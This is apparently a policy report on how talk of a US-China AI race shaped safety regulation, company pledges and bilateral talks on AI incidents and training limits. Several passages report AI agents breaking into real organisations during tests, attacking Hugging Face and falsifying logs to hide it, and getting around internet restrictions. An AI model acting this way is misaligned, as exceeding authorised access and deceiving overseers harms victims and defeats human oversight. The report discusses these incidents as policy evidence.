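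Newsom also had a large local industry to protect. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and would have had reason to fight the bill even if China had no AI companies. A year later, after DeepSeek's success had greatly increased talk of a race, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bills' different requirements explain his decisions better than competition with China does. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

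Companies have also tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*, and the senators who opposed it included those who describe AI competition as a race themselves.

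Donald Trump then tried to do part of the same thing without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, except those that protect children. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he also asked David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace the state laws. Companies have a reason to want a single law regardless of what China does, because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how many state legislatures it discourages from passing AI laws.

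### Biden's order and the Paris speech

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order was the main federal safety rule for AI. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing their most capable models (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, and the White House said its "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership.

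Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 to defend the repeal, but the model came out only on the day it happened, so it cannot have been the cause. The Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, arguing that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Party ideology is therefore enough to explain the decision, even without competition with China.

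Vice President JD Vance combined an economic argument with one about rivals at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a concern that would apply even without a rival. He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda, and told Europeans not to work with them. European governments could have accepted that second warning and still kept their safety rules.

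### Twelve days and sixty days

The race framing most clearly affected an order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Officials drafted it after becoming alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in software. Companies could have volunteered their most capable models for government testing up to 90 days before release. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the National Security Agency would have run secret tests to decide which models the system covered. Officials stated in the draft that it did not authorise any compulsory licensing.

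The White House postponed the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had called the president that morning. Earlier that week, he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). He now argued that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies build competing models, also spoke to Trump, though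 PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing for the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, so the industry was divided.

Competition with China may have been only the publicly acceptable reason for derailing Trump's AI executive order. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the plan was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

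The final order, which Trump signed on 2 June, helps to separate the two explanations. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft, but *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it gives the government up to 30 days to assess a model. A president who simply hated regulation would probably not have signed it. Shortening the testing period while keeping most of the text fits the worry about speed that Sacks had raised. The race framing may therefore have delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the testing period by sixty, although the companies could have refused the testing anyway.

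Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled procedure the government would improvise under pressure. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that forced it to switch off two models at a few hours' notice. This was a much heavier burden than voluntary testing, which the administration had already considered a burden.

### From "SICK conspiracy" to "I don't mind guardrails"

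In September 2026 Dario Amodei and other chief executives asked for slower AI development, and Trump refused. He called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (Associated Press, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to Trump's belief that AI leadership is a contest with China. But Trump and his allies also dismissed the executives' fears as exaggerated or self-serving, and people who do not believe in a danger have little reason to regulate it, whether or not there is a race.

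Congress did not intervene. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the parties remained divided.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even *Will ‘Self-Policing’ Be Sufficient for ‘Super Intelligence’?* (2026), an article on the conservative site The Patriot Post, questioned whether this was enough. The accord shows that Trump would accept safeguards as long as the companies enforced them themselves.

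After the midterm elections, Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told "60 Minutes" in an interview broadcast on 8 November, but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he also said China had no such restrictions. This is false, and his argument depends on it. If Chinese companies already have to pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot, an American test of similar length would not put American companies behind.

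On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed new controls on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any form of "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes the phrase as "robust regulation". He ruled out only international rules if he said "globalist", and could still sign a strict American law, but if he said "robust" he had withdrawn most of what he offered eleven days earlier.

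### What the companies promised and did

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This case ties safety to a race more directly than any other here, because the condition itself refers to the lead. But Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and it would have faced almost the same choice if China had no AI industry. Competition between companies can weaken a safety pledge even when nations aren't competing.

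Companies have also paused work while their competitors carried on. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into three real organisations during tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September, when another agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

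OpenAI paused even though it had told the White House in 2025 that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Serious accidents apparently outweighed the fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks. The accidents had also made rushing look bad for business, since few customers want an agent that attacks other companies. But both firms decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to resume, so the pauses are a poor substitute for rules.

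### China regulates, and Europe delays

China shows that a government can believe it is in a technological contest and still impose binding rules. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the required registration, according to Abiri. Most leading models completed it within weeks once the paperwork was standardized. In July 2026, China added rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

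Competition has weakened some Chinese rules. In 2024, when Beijing was anxious about American models, regulators simplified approvals after executives complained. They were much less willing to relax censorship, because the party fears losing control of information more than it fears delay. American politicians would presumably regulate catastrophic risks just as firmly if they feared them as much as the party fears losing that control.

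Europe has delayed AI rules without claiming to be in a race for superintelligence. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Britain delayed its planned AI bill, partly because ministers worried that strict rules would scare off investors. Governments evidently soften AI rules for ordinary economic reasons. Europe is an imperfect comparison, though, because its leaders worry about falling behind the United States and China, and Washington has pressed them to deregulate.

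### What voters say

American voters did not demand weaker rules. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks from AI, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn reports these results without the sample size or exact wording, and the institute has an interest in the answer. That same week, though, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to require pre-release tests.

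*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. People may support safety rules in other polls because the question doesn't mention a drawback, but this one said that development might slow. The Special Competitive Studies Project had no obvious reason to want this result, since its founder, Eric Schmidt, has long urged Washington to compete harder with China.

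A survey experiment can test the framing more directly by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports one such experiment, which surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. One group read a nationalist message about competition with China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth read no message. All then said how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

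People who had read about the dangers agreed more with cooperation than with investment. The other groups, including those who had read the nationalist message, agreed with both about equally. The experiment suggests that nationalist language alone does not easily turn the public against cooperation. But it took place long before ChatGPT was released and did not cover safety rules for companies.

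There is less evidence about the Chinese public, whose votes officials don't have to win. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The question did not mention a race, so the answers cannot show whether the framing makes Chinese people less interested in safety.

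### How much blame the framing deserves

If China had no AI industry, Andreessen Horowitz would still have fought SB 1047, Republicans would still have repealed Biden's order, and Anthropic would still have watched its rival OpenAI. Trump's own decisions are the most likely to have gone differently. He cited the lead over China as his reason in May and used the same argument in November, when he was otherwise offering to compromise. He may be rationalising a dislike of regulation, but the shorter testing period in the June order suggests that concern about speed changed at least one detail.

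People can believe in the race and still support safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has written, Transformer reports, that AI safety would be in real danger if another country set the world's standards, yet he reportedly wanted Trump to sign the testing order. Many Democrats argue that good rules would help America lead. Since people who accept the race framing disagree about regulation, other factors must explain their positions, and the obvious candidates are financial interest and attitudes to government.

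The race framing gives opponents of regulation an argument that is harder to check than their other ones. A legislator can ask a company what a safety test would cost and check the answer, but nobody can check how China would use a three-month delay. The AI Now Institute calls the arms race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it ties their profits to national security. That link can make a modest delay for one company sound like a danger to the country.

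This advantage is greater for blocking laws than for passing them. A company that wants no federal safety law only needs Congress to stay divided, and doubts about China can help keep it that way. To override state laws, the companies needed a majority, but only one senator sided with them. The race framing is therefore probably partly responsible for the lack of binding federal rules, but less so than the companies that had the most to lose from them and the politicians who disliked regulation before China entered the debate.

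## Can the rivals agree on safety while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They have not agreed on any limit on how powerful their AI systems become or how fast they build them.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and told their officials to continue the discussion. Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent a large delegation and had high hopes, but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" regard any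 American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Their suspicion was understandable, because the US government wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI after spending 19 months cutting off China's supply of advanced chips.

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published wording would allow AI to sort radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. Press reports often describe it more broadly, as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make the launch decision. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

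Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to keep talking to China, but says they did not seem very interested. Their attitude changed in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump visited Beijing that May, the two sides quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

At the Beijing summit, the US and Chinese leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A new Board of Trade would handle "non-sensitive goods", leaving advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", as CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and thought the meeting had made the two countries' discussions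 of AI more pragmatic.

### One agreement with two names

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, took charge of the AI dialogue. They held a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have their leaders' trust and are used to bargaining with each other. But the arrangement ties AI safety to the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue. Bessent is also an unlikely person to seek agreement with China on AI, since two weeks earlier he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

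The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements side by side. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits", to meet again in or by November, and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

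The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but China has not confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The disagreement is harmless for now because the White House uses "SI" for AI in general. It could cause trouble if the two governments ever write rules for superintelligence in the strict sense, because they would need a word that the White House already uses more broadly.

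The leaders also differed over what the talks were for. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry later called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, so he is unlikely to accept this.

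### Shenzhen and a promise nobody wrote down

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies, and three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen.

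Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. It includes no reply from Trump, and doesn't mention a working incident channel or the dialogue session due that month. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

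On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding because it also covers conventional weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

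Much depends on what "involved" means. The Pentagon's Maven system helped planners select over 1,000 targets in a day during the campaign against Iran. If one officer had approved them all, working around the clock, he would have had less than a minute and a half for each, so he would have been involved but hardly in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

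Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not say which ones. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down a hospital's computers in Wuhan, China might take it for an American attack. To prevent that, the American company running the test would have to notice what its agent was doing and tell Washington, which would have to reach someone in Beijing who would believe the explanation.

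Paul Triolo told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before the governments could report them to each other. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why speed matters. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent that week planning its response.

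The governments also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests reporting any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the loss of a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each would reveal something about an American or Chinese laboratory. Reporting only serious harm would protect more secrets, but the warning might come after the damage.

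Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that ordered an attack will not report it, so after an attack, governments would mainly use the channel to deny responsibility. Denials are still useful if criminals have stolen a model and one government is about to blame the other.

Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff to answer the other, perhaps at an existing AI safety body. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The American experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence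 minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

The hardest part is protecting secrets. Beijing would want to know how the agent got in and how to stop it, but a full answer could reveal what the model can do or describe a flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides handle such information. They could agree in advance on a short form that lists the time of the incident, the systems affected and the signs of an intrusion, but leaves out details about the model. A hospital could use that information to defend itself, but it might not convince suspicious military leaders that the attack was an accident.

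People are also more likely to believe a warning from someone they already know. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first emergency. Xiao, the Tsinghua University scholar who criticises the race narrative, suggests that they run exercises, jointly or in parallel, in which an AI system fails and one side misreads the failure.

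### Does talk of a race prevent agreement?

The most direct evidence that the race framing makes agreement on safety harder comes from Aalok Mehta of CSIS. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw the race as "winner-takes-all" and thought the United States had to speed up to win it. A participant at the Shanghai AI conference in 2025 said that Washington's declaration of a race for "global dominance" had made life very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails.

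Race framing can also make contact between scientists look disloyal. The China Initiative, a federal campaign against espionage, left some Chinese-American researchers afraid to apply for grants. In September 2025 a House committee criticized the Pentagon for funding research that Americans had done with Chinese partners. Some of that research may well have helped the Chinese armed forces. But to agree on what counts as a dangerous model, the two governments will need engineers who know each other, and American engineers now have good reason to avoid traveling to meet their Chinese counterparts.

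Yet the Trump administration agreed to a dialogue only four months after Mehta spoke, though its language had not softened. The leader of the American side is the man who said that nothing else would matter if China won. New dangers explain the agreement better than rhetoric does. Mythos frightened both governments in the spring, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer.

Many specialists think the rivalry itself is the obstacle to agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the modest results of September may be close to the most that the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each would worry about what it might give away even if no politician spoke of a race. The Geneva talks support this view, since the Chinese delegates complained about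 chip controls rather than speeches.

Daniel Remler, who took part in those talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims, and says it did not choose to fall behind. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing could win concessions by pleading that it is behind, and cites as a precedent China's entry into the World Trade Organization on terms that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Drexel goes furthest in *Promethean Rivalry*, blaming "China's diplomatic intransigence" for the poor prospects of cooperation and arguing that near-equality with such a rival would start a race to the bottom. He wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can, but would still continue diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety.

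Xiao blames the race narrative for making cooperation look like surrender, but she calls the lack of trust "the core constraint". In her view, better language would help but would not be enough. That seems right for the agreements reached so far, which required so little that politicians could sign them and keep talking about winning. The framing probably does more harm when an agreement requires a real sacrifice. A president who has told voters that the winner takes everything can accept a hotline but will struggle to explain why he agreed to slow down.

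### Asking China to slow down

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" brought the speed of AI development into public debate. China's commerce ministry quickly attacked Amodei's plan, which would have kept China behind.

Even a fairer proposal would be hard to agree on, because Chinese models trailed American ones by four to eight months in mid-2026. If both countries accepted a speed limit and developed AI at the same reduced pace, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead set a ceiling on capability at the current American level, China would reach it within months and the American lead would be gone. Washington should therefore prefer a speed limit and Beijing a ceiling, even if both sincerely want to avoid a disaster.

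Chinese institutions have been more willing to discuss definitions. CICIR, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks, and Xiao also recommends talks on terminology. People using an incident channel would need shared terms to know what to report, because "loss of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores its instructions or a system that nobody can switch off. Talks on terminology may still be a way to avoid the subject. Sam Bresnick of CSET calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit".

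### Checking a limit on training

Each side would also want proof that the other was obeying a limit. Checking is easier because training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is difficult to hide. Biden's 2023 executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, a cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H200s would need a little over three months to reach that threshold, while 750 chips would need more than ten years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres and concentrate on large ones.

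They would first need a list of where the chips are. Chipmakers know how many they have sold, and inspectors can count the machines in a building, but some chips are already missing from any such list. One estimate puts China's black market in chips at $1 billion. At an assumed $33,000 each, that would buy about 30,000 chips, enough for the three-month run just described. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to open Huawei's production records to foreigners.

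The inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the operator save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data and settings it used. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random and repeat it on machines they trusted. If they got the same model, the record for that stretch would be accurate.

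No rival governments are known to have tried this. Both sides would have to accept the machines that repeat the training, and each would suspect the other of bugging them to steal its models. Modern training is also harder to check, because models now learn partly by attempting huge numbers of problems, and much of that activity resembles ordinary use. Developers also need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a computing threshold that catches every dangerous model today would miss some later.

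Counting chips at declared sites could start fairly soon if both governments wanted it. Checking how those chips are used, without exposing company secrets, would take years of joint testing unless both sides accepted rough answers. The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree on limits before they accept inspections. The first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites, and the two countries accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in a treaty of 1987. Satellites are less useful for checking limits on AI, because they can count missile silos but can't see the model inside a data centre.

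The Gulf states are not part of the US-China dialogue. They would matter to any limit on training, because an American company that had to stop at home could continue in Abu Dhabi if the limit didn't apply there. The UAE may be one of the easier places to count American chips, since American officials already monitor some buyers there. But China would want to inspect the data centres itself, and the UAE got its chips partly by promising to end its AI ties with China.
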